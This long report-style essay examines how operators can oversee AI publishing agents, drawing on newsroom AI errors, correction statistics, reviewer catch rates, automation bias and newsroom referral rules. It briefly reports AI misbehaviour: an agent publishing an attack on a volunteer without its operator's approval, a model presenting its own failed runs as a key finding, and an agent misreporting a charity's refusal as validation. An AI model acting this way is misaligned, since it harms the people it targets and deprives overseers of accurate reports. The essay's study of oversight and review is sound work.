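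The Post launched the podcasts anyway. Its product team recommended labelling them as a work in progress and working through the remaining problems with the newsroom after release. A spokesperson said that the podcasts were still in beta and that this was how companies develop digital products. Within 48 hours, four people at the paper told Tani about mistakes, including invented quotations and passages that presented a source's opinion as the paper's own (*Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, 2025).

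A beta release is most useful for finding problems that testing has missed. The Post's tests had already found the problems, and reviewers had concluded that more small changes to the prompt were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes". The release could still show whether people wanted the product, but the Post could have learned much of that from a smaller group of listeners who had agreed to report errors.

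NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) notes that the newspaper's app advises listeners to "verify information" against the original articles. This leaves listeners responsible for finding errors. Someone who chose a podcast to avoid reading is unlikely to look up the article, and an invented quotation sounds the same as a real one. Personalisation makes errors even harder to catch, because an error may reach only one listener and no editor can hear every version. A small operator might reasonably publish a clearly labelled experimental feed, but should expect its audience to report very few errors.

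### Errors in 2026

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article by two human writers about MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, then retracted it the same day because it contained invented quotations from Shambaugh. One of the writers said he was ill and hurrying, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for a quotation, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh had noticed that the words weren't his and publicly asked for a correction.

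The error was therefore detected within hours, but by the person the site had misquoted. The site's editor-in-chief said that a review of recent work had found no further problems and that the incident appeared to be isolated. How reassuring this is depends on how many articles the review covered. If staff had checked every quotation in 30 articles against its source and found none invented, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of articles with an invented quotation would still be about 10%.

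In a case at the Sacramento Bee in April 2026, an AI-rewritten article confused the accounts of different women who had accused a politician of sexual assault. The newspaper's owner, McClatchy, uses an AI tool to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes how the reporters behind the original story reviewed the new version and missed the error. Once someone noticed it, the paper removed the sentence containing it but published no correction. McClatchy maintained that reporters had confirmed the article as factual, and that an editor had changed a line because it was unclear which witness it referred to.

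The Bee found and fixed a serious error but published no correction, so a count of published corrections would miss it. The same CJR article reports that the New York Times published a correction after an AI tool turned a summary of a Canadian politician's views into a quotation. Judged by the number of corrections, the Times would look worse than the Bee because it had been more open.

### What a count of corrections measures

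The number of corrections depends on three rates. Let e be the share of items that contain a fault, d the share of those faults that the publisher finds out about, and c the share of known faults that it publicly corrects. If each faulty item contains one fault, the share of items with a correction is

e·d·c

In Maier's study of newspaper corrections, sources returned roughly 2,480 stories and found errors in 1,220, an error rate of about 49%. The papers corrected 23 of these stories, or 0.9%, so a reader who judged the papers by their corrections would have put the error rate at about a fiftieth of its true value. CNET corrected 53% of its 77 AI articles, which makes it look more than fifty times worse than the newspapers. Most of that gap comes from differences in how many errors were detected and corrected, because CNET audited every article and corrected what it found. Before the audit,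 the same articles would have looked nearly faultless.

Two hypothetical operators show how the same count can arise from very different output. Each publishes 1,000 posts.

| | Good agent, attentive operator | Poor agent, inattentive operator |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty posts | 10 | 200 |
| Faults the operator finds | 9 (90%) | 10 (5%) |
| Public corrections | 9 (100%) | 9 (90%) |
| Faults left uncorrected | 1 | 191 |

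Both operators can truthfully report correcting fewer than 1% of their posts. If the second doubled its detection rate next year, it would have to report about twice as many corrections, even though its agent was no worse.

News organisations have published more corrections after they began looking for mistakes or inviting readers to report them. After National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, adopted a policy of actively looking for mistakes, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years, according to Nieman Reports. More careless journalism can't explain such a large and sudden increase. The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, by which time it was inviting readers to report errors by email and on a free telephone line. Slate attributes the increase to these invitations, though other things will also have changed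 over 22 years.

An operator can estimate e and d separately by having two people read the same posts independently. Suppose both read 200 posts, the first finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 faults are on both lists. The first reader caught 6 of the second reader's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If 12 faults are 60% of the total, there are about 20, or one for every ten posts, and the two readers together missed about four. The estimate is rough with numbers this small. The estimated total will also be too low if some faults are hard for anyone to spot, such as an invented quotation when neither reader opens the source.

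Charnley's method is better for those faults. The operator of the 20-a-day account could pick 30 posts a year that name somebody and ask each person whether the post is accurate. Unlike a newspaper's sources, these people never agreed to take part, so some won't welcome the question. The operator should write to them personally instead of leaving it to the agent. A contact address on the account's profile is less intrusive, but if those people behave like Maier's sources, only about one in ten of those who spot an error will use it.

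## Experiments on people and programs that check text

CNET's expert editors missed many faults in the site's AI-written articles. Halving a reader's catch rate doubles the average detection delay, so an operator needs at least a rough idea of that rate. Reviewing a publishing agent may be harder than reviewing CNET's articles, because the reader can see only sound items for months and then has to notice a faulty one.

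### Rare faults

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in simulated baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the scans contained one, and 30% when one scan in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect with letters, road hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. Training doesn't remove it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which radiologists and American airport screeners showed the effect.

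People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before they report a target, or let their attention drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer targets.

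These experiments used images, so the result may not fully carry over to posts. Someone looking for a T among Ls knows what shape to look for and can give up before looking everywhere, whereas a reader usually finishes a two-sentence post but doesn't know in advance what a fault will look like. Stopping early is therefore a bigger problem with a long essay than with a post, while a wandering mind affects both. Faults are also rarer in publishing. In the earlier example, one post in 5,000 attacked a named person, which is 50 times rarer than the targets in Wolfe's hardest condition. It seems safer to assume that the catch rate for such posts is below the 70% his participants managed than above it.

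### Deference to a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%. The experiment shows that experts will defer heavily to a system after seeing only ten of its suggestions, but it can't show how much of the deference those ten correct suggestions caused, because every participant saw them first.

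Doctors also defer to written advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which some physicians received advice containing errors and others received error-free advice. All had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice. According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, the error-free group was 84.9% accurate and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower. Because both groups had AI advice, this difference measures the effect of the errors, although the newsletter attributes it to "AI exposure".

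Other studies found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. The 560 assessments include some where the advice was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it made the resulting errors larger.

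The figure may be low partly because the pathologists committed to an answer first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research on automation bias, says asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. It may also have helped that the pathologists were doing their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that found it used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. An operator who is responsible for the account has more reason to read carefully than a contractor paid per post.

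The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. Many review screens add this kind of extra work, because approving a post takes one click and stopping it requires a written reason. An operator can let the reviewer stop a post with one click too, and ask for the reason later.

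*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A paragraph in which an agent argues that its post is accurate is therefore likely to increase over-reliance, while a link to the exact sentence in the source probably helps. Highlighting doubtful claims also has a drawback, because people who use an automated aid tend to miss problems it hasn't flagged. A reader could avoid this by reading the plain text first and then switching on the highlights.

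*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that telling experts whether a person or an AI wrote a text changed how much they edited it. It also cites an experiment with German theses in which evaluators preferred versions labelled as human-written, even when the labels were false. A reviewer who dislikes AI writing may judge an agent's style harshly but still accept its factual claims.

Careful human checking can work very well in the right conditions. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those drafts, and a clinician who was at the appointment knows what the patient said. A publishing agent's reviewer usually has neither advantage, because errors are rare and the draft may be the reviewer's only source of information about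 the event it describes.

### Approval by habit

Coding agents offer the best data on people who approve one small action after another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

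That figure doesn't prove carelessness, just as a low refusal rate for drafts doesn't, because nearly all the requests may be fine. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to say no, but a plan is more likely than a single command to contain something they dislike. Separating careful approval from habit requires knowing which requests were bad.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request on screen with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

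The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also justifying a decision to replace manual approval with the automated check. Its announcement omits how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the experiment resembles reviewing posts more than baggage screening does, because the testers read short pieces of text, nearly all of them harmless. If an operator who read one post in ten caught 13.6% of the faulty posts they read, the average wait to discover a fault that affects 5% of posts would rise from ten days to more than ten weeks.

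People who tire of approving may also stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. An operator who has to approve 20 harmless jokes a day may do the same. Requiring approval only for posts that name someone would reduce the number to about one a day, and the operator would have a reason to look at each.

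### Language models as reviewers

Most recent tests of language models as checkers use scientific papers, because researchers can plant errors in them and count how many a model finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Running the same model three times found no more errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

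In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers to test 12 AI systems. Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%. The choice of model mattered most. With the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found.

The models were weakest at checking claims about other people's work. On astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found about 76% of the mathematical errors but only 18% of the citation errors, in which a paper misreports a source. The team's own system, which has to retrieve the cited papers and read them, found 47% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%. On machine-learning papers this advantage disappeared, apparently because the models' training had already covered the literature. Checking an agent's post about last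 night's council meeting is more like the astrophysics case. The checker needs the minutes because no model can have learned about the meeting in training.

Human reviewers don't set a high standard. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined 36,464 submissions to a machine-learning conference and found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of two others. Sixteen of the 20 models tested agreed with the human average more closely than a single human did. King and Worthington (2026) conclude in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Both results concern the quality of a whole review, but a publishing agent's reviewer mainly needs to catch the occasional serious fault.

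Models can still misjudge their own work. Epoch AI, a research group, tested leading models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. In one test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up in November, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

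*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference more precisely. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce the bias.

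Some of the apparent favouritism that models show towards their own answers is error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for the mistakes that judges make when they can't tell which answer is right. This removed nearly all of the measured bias on a set of mathematics problems, but seven of 11 models still showed bias on a multiple-choice test. Ranking answers also differs from finding faults, so a model may like its own prose and still notice a wrong date in it. Still, having a different company's model check the posts costs almost nothing, so an operator has little reason to risk the bias.

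The benefit of doing so is limited because models share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In a separate group of ten smaller judges, the errors overlapped so much that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among leading models, but much less overlap between leading models and small open ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised judging software, a different kind of program, also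 repeated language models' errors.

People notice some of what models miss. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues of 1,404 conference submissions, in which eight models together failed to mention 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Two checkers should therefore each reach a verdict before seeing the other's.

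Suppose a program screens every post and flags 5% of the account's harmless posts and most of the attacks. The operator then has about 365 flagged posts to read each year, which takes an hour and a half in total, and about one of them is an attack. That is much more frequent than one in 5,000 but still rarer than the targets in Wolfe's experiment, so the operator may get used to dismissing flags.

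### Two readers who each catch 60%

Suppose two readers each check the same 100 faulty posts, and each catches 60. If their misses are independent, the second reader catches 60% of the 40 posts the first missed, which is 24, so together they catch 84.

Now suppose that neither reader can detect 30 of the 100 faults. For example, a post might say truthfully that a man was arrested but leave out that a court later cleared him. Neither reader looks the case up, so both approve the post. Each reader's 60 catches then all come from the other 70 faults, a catch rate of about 86%. Both readers miss about 14% × 14%, or 2%, of those 70, which is between one and two faults. Together they catch about 69, so the second reader adds nine catches instead of 24.

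The general formula uses the correlation ρ between the two readers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. If each reader misses a share m of the faults, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

Hossain and colleagues' figures give an idea of realistic values of ρ, although they come from models choosing between responses.

| Overlap between the two readers | Faults both miss | Faults the pair catches |
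|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 16 | 84 |
| As in the group of ten smaller judges (ρ = 0.21) | 21 | 79 |
| As among the three leading models (ρ = 0.56) | 29 | 71 |
| 30 faults that neither can see (ρ = 0.64) | 31 | 69 |
| Identical blind spots (ρ = 1) | 40 | 60 |

Estimating the total number of faults from the overlap between the two readers' lists leaves out faults that neither reader can see. In the example with 30 such faults, about 51 faults appear on both lists, which gives an estimated total of about 70. The operator would conclude that the pair had caught nearly everything, even though 31 faulty posts had got through.

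A person and a program checking text together may also miss omissions. Every program in Litvak's test failed to catch them, and *For the record* notes that clinicians may find them especially hard to spot in drafted notes. A second reader who checks the post against its source is likely to help more than one who only rereads the post.

### Planted faults and other remedies

An operator can measure the catch rate by adding posts with known faults to those awaiting review and counting how many the reader stops. Airports do this with software that projects images of weapons onto scans of real bags, then notifies the screener that the image was a test. A person who runs an account alone can have a program write and insert the faulty posts, as long as the software deletes any that the reader approves. Someone who reads 730 posts a year would see about 37 planted ones if one in 20 were planted.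 Reading them would take nine minutes in total and measure a catch rate of 60% to within about 16 percentage points.

The planted faults must not be too easy to find. Litvak's first set was so obvious that the models found nearly all of them, so he had to start deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. An operator who plants only crude insults will measure a high catch rate but won't learn how often checkers catch false accusations in polite language.

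Planted errors can also make a reader better at finding real ones. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more of the real targets when the experimenters added 50 extra trials with known targets and showed them the answer after each, and false alarms stayed rare. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common. They also suggested that the extra targets mainly helped people find similar ones, so planting wrong dates would probably not help a reader notice defamation.

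Other experiments give less favourable evidence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. False alarms are a serious problem in radiology, but a small one for an account that can replace a joke in seconds. In a breast-screening experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than a second reader. Becker and colleagues note that one study found second readers reduced the low-prevalence effect, while another found they did not.

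Results from Anthropic's testers indirectly support smaller batches. The testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, but this doesn't prove that larger batches make reviewers miss more, because testers who worked through more requests may have differed from the rest in other ways. Switching to smaller batches adds little work. Reading the account's 20 posts every day takes five minutes, while reading a weekly batch of 140 takes 35 minutes and goes well past the point at which the testers were catching one dangerous command in 20.

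Rotating readers probably does less to counter the tendency to miss rare errors. Becker and colleagues gave participants only 50 practice trials to get used to rare targets, which suggests that a new reader's extra alertness may fade within three days of the account's posts. A new reader is more useful for knowing different things. Someone who follows local politics may recognise that a councillor never said the words in a post, even if a colleague has approved similar posts for months.

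## Newsroom rules for referral, refusal and correction

News organisations had to decide what to read closely, what to refuse and how to correct mistakes long before software could write articles. Many wrote rules that their staff follow every day on deadline. These rules are good evidence of what a busy organisation can manage but weaker evidence of what prevents harm, because few researchers have tested them by experiment. Rules about AI are newer. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a research review, warns that research moves more slowly than newsroom policy, which lags behind the technology. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes organisations where journalists use tools like ChatGPT without any formal policy or oversight, often for lack of resources.

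### Referral at the BBC

The BBC's Editorial Guidelines, the rulebook for its programme makers, contain a well-developed set of escalation rules. Producers normally decide for themselves what goes into a programme. For certain listed subjects, however, they must refer the decision to a named senior level before going ahead, however confident they are. The 2019 edition included these examples:

| What the producer wants to do | Where the decision goes |
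|---|---|
| Record someone secretly | The Editorial Policy team for advice, then a senior editor for approval |
| Confront someone for an interview without approaching them first | A senior editor |
| Broadcast the strongest swear words | The controller of the channel or station |
| Commission a political opinion poll | The BBC's chief political adviser |

The level of referral depends on the kind of risk. A channel controller can judge what an audience will tolerate, but polls go to a specialist because a badly worded one could damage the BBC's reputation for impartiality. For subjects that aren't on the list, producers refer anything they are unsure about, and more contentious questions go to someone more senior.

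Referral also leaves a record. The BBC's *Radio Compliance Procedures*, an older document submitted as evidence to a British public inquiry into the press, describes a form on which producers note any compliance problems and whom they consulted. Related BBC guidance makes the senior editor jointly responsible for the final decision to broadcast, while the producer remains responsible for following the rules. This discourages producers from referring a problem and then forgetting about it.

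The referral system can still fail. In October 2008 the presenters Russell Brand and Jonathan Ross recorded a BBC radio show in which they left obscene voicemail messages for the actor Andrew Sachs about his granddaughter. Staff referred the recording to the station's controller, who approved it by email based on a short summary in which a colleague wrongly stated that Sachs was happy with the material. Britain's broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, later fined the BBC £150,000.

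### Referral rules for a publishing agent

Copying the BBC's referral list is safer for an operator than copying its reliance on judgement. An experienced producer often senses that something is contentious, but the agent MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer without first asking its operator. The triggers for referral should therefore be subjects that software can detect, and the software should hold any post that matches, whether or not the agent sees a problem.

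| Trigger | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The post names a private person | Holds it | The operator, after reading the post and its source |
| The post accuses a named person or organisation of wrongdoing | Holds it, and discards it if nobody answers | The operator and a second person |
| The post gives advice on health or voting | Holds it, or substitutes a link to an official source | Someone who knows the subject |
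| Someone complains about the agent | Stops the agent from replying to that person | The operator, who writes the answer |

The last rule exists because an agent that answers its own critics can turn a small mistake into an argument. The rule also ensures that the operator hears about complaints.

These rules would add little work for the hypothetical account that publishes 20 posts a day. About one of its posts a day names somebody. If one name in five belongs to a private person, the first rule would hold about six posts a month, and checking them against their sources at ten minutes each would take an hour a month. Accusations are harder for software to recognise than names, so the second rule probably needs a language model to flag them.

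The Sachs case suggests sending the reviewer the exact post and the source rather than a summary, especially if the agent would write the summary. In the AI Village, an agent misread a charity's refusal and told the other agents that the charity had validated their tool. It would presumably have told a reviewer the same.

Someone who runs an account alone has no channel controller to ask for approval, but can still get advice, which the BBC treats separately. A friend who agrees to read one doubtful post a month has no authority over the account, but may notice that a joke about a neighbour is cruel. If the friend is away, the operator can hold the post or drop it.

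### Editing a report and refusing a column

A newspaper editor can ask for a source for a news report, cut a paragraph or rewrite the opening, and readers assume that the paper stands behind every sentence. An opinion column belongs much more to its author. The editor still checks the facts and the legal risk and may suggest changes, but an editor who can't accept the argument usually has to refuse the column rather than rewrite it.

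Refusals can be very rare. Ruth Marcus resigned from The Washington Post in March 2025 after its publisher declined to run her column disagreeing with owner Jeff Bezos's new limits on the opinion section. She wrote that nothing like it had happened to her in almost two decades as a columnist. The cartoonist Ann Telnaes had left the paper two months earlier, after an editor rejected her drawing of Bezos and other billionaires kneeling before Donald Trump. She believed the editor had objected to its target. He said he rejected it because the section had just run a column on the same subject and had another scheduled.

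Outsiders can't settle that disagreement, because "we have just covered this" can be a sensible reason for refusal or a convenient excuse. An operator who adopts the columnist model should therefore write down the grounds for refusal before the agent submits anything. A newsletter might refuse essays that make a factual claim about a real person without a source, reveal private information, give advice that could injure someone, or repeat a recent issue. The operator should also list what isn't a ground for refusal, starting with criticism of the operator, since readers have most reason to doubt an editor's motives when an essay criticizes the operator.

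Marcus and Telnaes could both tell the public what had happened, but a publishing agent usually can't, because the person who refuses its essay also controls its account. Without a public log, nobody outside would know about the refusals. A log like this is the main thing missing from Claude's Corner, which otherwise follows the columnist model closely.

The model also needs a label and a disclaimer. In a newspaper, the word "Opinion" means that the editor may disagree with the piece. An AI column needs a second label because readers also want to know what wrote it. Business Insider's experience shows how much this can matter. According to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, the site removed two personal essays by a supposed freelancer that appeared to be AI-written, saying they didn't meet its standards. It later piloted AI-generated stories under the byline "Business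 Insider AI News Desk", with human editors overseeing them. The subjects were also very different, which matters because readers of a lottery result mainly need the right numbers, while a first-person essay is worthless as testimony if nobody had the experience.

The columnist model suits a newsletter whose readers want to know what a model writes when people leave it alone. It makes little sense for an agent that posts council news, where nobody cares whether a sentence is the agent's own and correcting a wrong date is quicker than refusing the post. Even for essays, the operator can return a draft with a note about a doubtful fact and ask for a revision, much as editors do with columnists.

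### Corrections that readers can see

The Guardian corrects significant errors in the article itself and adds a dated footnote describing the change. It may fix a spelling slip without a note, because notes about every comma would hide the important ones. An edit needs a note if the earlier version would have left a reader believing something false. By that standard, the Sacramento Bee should have added a note when it removed the sentence that confused two women's accounts.

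Under The Washington Post's published standards, staff should correct an error made on a social network on that same network, and follow a mistaken news alert with a second alert. As a rule the paper doesn't remove articles on request. If the subject of an article says it is wrong, staff investigate and publish a correction or a follow-up where one is due.

The Associated Press (AP) has told its staff to correct a bad social media post by openly admitting the mistake and explaining what was wrong. It also told them to consult a manager before deleting a tweet, partly because other people's copies stay in circulation after deletion.

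An agent's operator could adopt most of this unchanged. On a social network, the operator can publish the correction both as a reply to the faulty post and as a new post, since people who saw the original are unlikely to return to it. In a newsletter, the operator can put the correction at the top of the next issue, or send it at once if someone might act on the error.

Newspapers' reluctance to delete suits a channel that serves as a public record better than an automated joke account. Jokes don't need a permanent public archive, and an attack on a private person keeps doing harm while it stays up. The operator should delete such a post, keep a private copy, and announce that the account has removed a false statement about someone. The announcement shouldn't repeat the accusation, and it should name the person only if they want it to, because a correction can spread a claim to people who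 missed the original.

Newspapers also differ on who decides whether a complaint is justified. At the Guardian, an independent readers' editor decides, and only the Scott Trust, which owns the paper, can dismiss the readers' editor. The paper's own editor therefore can't overrule or remove the person judging the complaint. The New York Times abolished a similar post, the public editor, in 2017. Its publisher argued that readers and social media users together now served as a watchdog. That may be reasonable for a newspaper with millions of critical readers, but an obscure account has few, and even at newspapers, most people who find an error about themselves don't report it. A small operator could instead name one outside person on the account's profile and promise to publish any correction that person asks for.

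None of these arrangements should depend entirely on complaints. The BBC can start investigations itself under a procedure that Ofcom describes in a protocol. Senior managers can use it when there are strong grounds to believe that a programme broke a guideline and the matter looks serious enough to investigate immediately. Similarly, an operator who finds one invented quotation can check every other quotation from that month without waiting for a complaint.

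### What newsrooms let AI publish

The BBC's guidelines, revised in 2025, require human oversight and editorial approval for any product that uses AI, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. The BBC must also be open with audiences about its use of AI, in a way that suits the context. The trade site IBC reports that the BBC will label AI where audiences might otherwise feel misled, for example in live text commentaries. The requirement to approve a "product" could mean that an editor approves every item, or that an editor approves a commentary tool once and then supervises it.

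AP's rule is stricter. Its guidelines, revised in July 2026, require a journalist to review all AI output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). Journalists may use AI for early research, translation, transcription, headlines and story summaries, but not in place of original reporting, fact-checking or editorial judgement. The rule is presumably aimed at language models, since AP began sending template-written earnings stories straight to customers in 2014.

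AP has allowed more uses of generative AI over time while keeping human review. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* set out AP's first standards in 2023 and stated that the central role of its journalists would not change. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes a later version that permitted experiments in three areas, including Spanish translation. In each area, an AP journalist had to edit and vet the result before publication.

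Fabrice Fries, chairman of the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), said in November 2026 that AI can assist the agency's journalism but "we cannot generate content with AI" (Chen, 2026, *Human judgment must guide AI use in journalism, says AFP chairman*). The A.V. Club's *AI Policy* goes further and bans AI-written articles from the American culture site. At the New York Times, staff may use approved AI tools, but freelancers may not use them even to tidy or rephrase their copy, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). The stricter rule for freelancers makes sense because a newspaper knows less about how they work.

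A publishing agent with no editor checking its work would break AP's rule, and AFP and the A.V. Club wouldn't allow one even if an editor read its output. These organisations already pay editors to read everything they publish, so reading AI output would add less to their costs than to a hobbyist's. They also publish accusations, election results and war reporting. Their rules show how careful publishers handle high-stakes material, but they are weaker guidance for a feed of tide times.

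A test at a creative radio station came closer to low-stakes publishing. On 27 April 2023, after three months of preparation, the Swiss public station Couleur 3 broadcast AI-written scripts in cloned voices of its presenters from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. The station's head, Antoine Multone, says in the Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station* that people read every script first because the station was "really scared" of putting fake news on air. Full review was feasible for 13 hours of scripted radio, but that doesn't show that it would be feasible for a station like Andon FM's that runs day and night for months. Couleur 3 didn't tell listeners what they were hearing until noon, but it has since promised to disclose AI use in anything its audience can hear.

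### The Politico arbitration

A dispute at the American news outlet Politico tested how a newsroom's standards apply to a product that no editor reads. The journalists' union contract, ratified in 2024, required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that materially affected journalists' jobs. It also required AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

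The union argued that management had launched two AI products without notice, bargaining or oversight. Live Summaries put AI-written updates on the homepage during the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. Capitol AI Report-Builder wrote reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers. The case reached a hearing in July 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*).

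Management argued that the tools were experiments and that the newsroom's standards didn't apply to them. Deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz testified that Report-Builder sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff didn't review its output (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). He also conceded that he wouldn't publish some of its reports as articles, because the information in them didn't reflect reality.

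Part of this argument is reasonable. A report that software writes when a subscriber asks for it resembles a search result more than an article, and no editor could have read each one in advance without changing the service completely. But management also argued that the standards requiring review didn't apply because no one reviewed the reports, which would let any operator escape a standard by not enforcing it.

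The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to the union's account, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had published the summaries prominently without human editing and had not corrected their errors. The reports contained "glaring errors" beneath headlines and alongside citations to named journalists' work. He wrote that AI was clearly better if the goal was speed, but that the way Politico had used it could not yet match the accuracy and accountability of human work.

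Ponsford (2025) reports in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* that Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision but had to adapt quickly to a changing market. Politico later agreed to close Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

The ruling interprets one contract. It doesn't oblige other publishers to review AI output or provide an error rate, but its reasoning is useful to an operator who wants to call a channel experimental. The reports carried Politico's name and cited its reporters, so subscribers could reasonably expect Politico's usual accuracy. An operator who wants a lower standard for an experiment should give it a separate name and tell readers what nobody has checked.

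The summaries also show how formal review can fail in practice. MediaPost said that the tool behind them was subject to editorial control but updated so quickly that editors could barely keep up.

### What readers say they want

In the summer of 2025, the Reuters Institute surveyed people in six countries, including Britain, the United States and Japan, for its *Generative AI and News Report 2025*. It asked how comfortable they were with news produced in different ways.

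| How the news is made | Share who are comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely by a person | 62% |
| Mostly by a person, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Entirely by AI | 12% |

Adding human oversight to AI-written news raises readers' comfort by nine points, and having a person do most of the work raises it by another 22. Readers may care more about who writes the news than about who checks it, or they may doubt that anyone checks. Only a third of respondents thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing. An operator who reviews every post can't assume readers will believe that the review happens, and might do better to say exactly what a person reads and to publish corrections.

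The survey asked about news in general, which includes wars and elections. People who subscribe to an AI's essays have already accepted that an AI writes them, and the figures don't show how they would feel about an issue that no person had read before publication. Comfort is also a poor measure of safety, because a reader can be comfortable with a fluent post that contains a false accusation.

### Where a reporter differs from an agent

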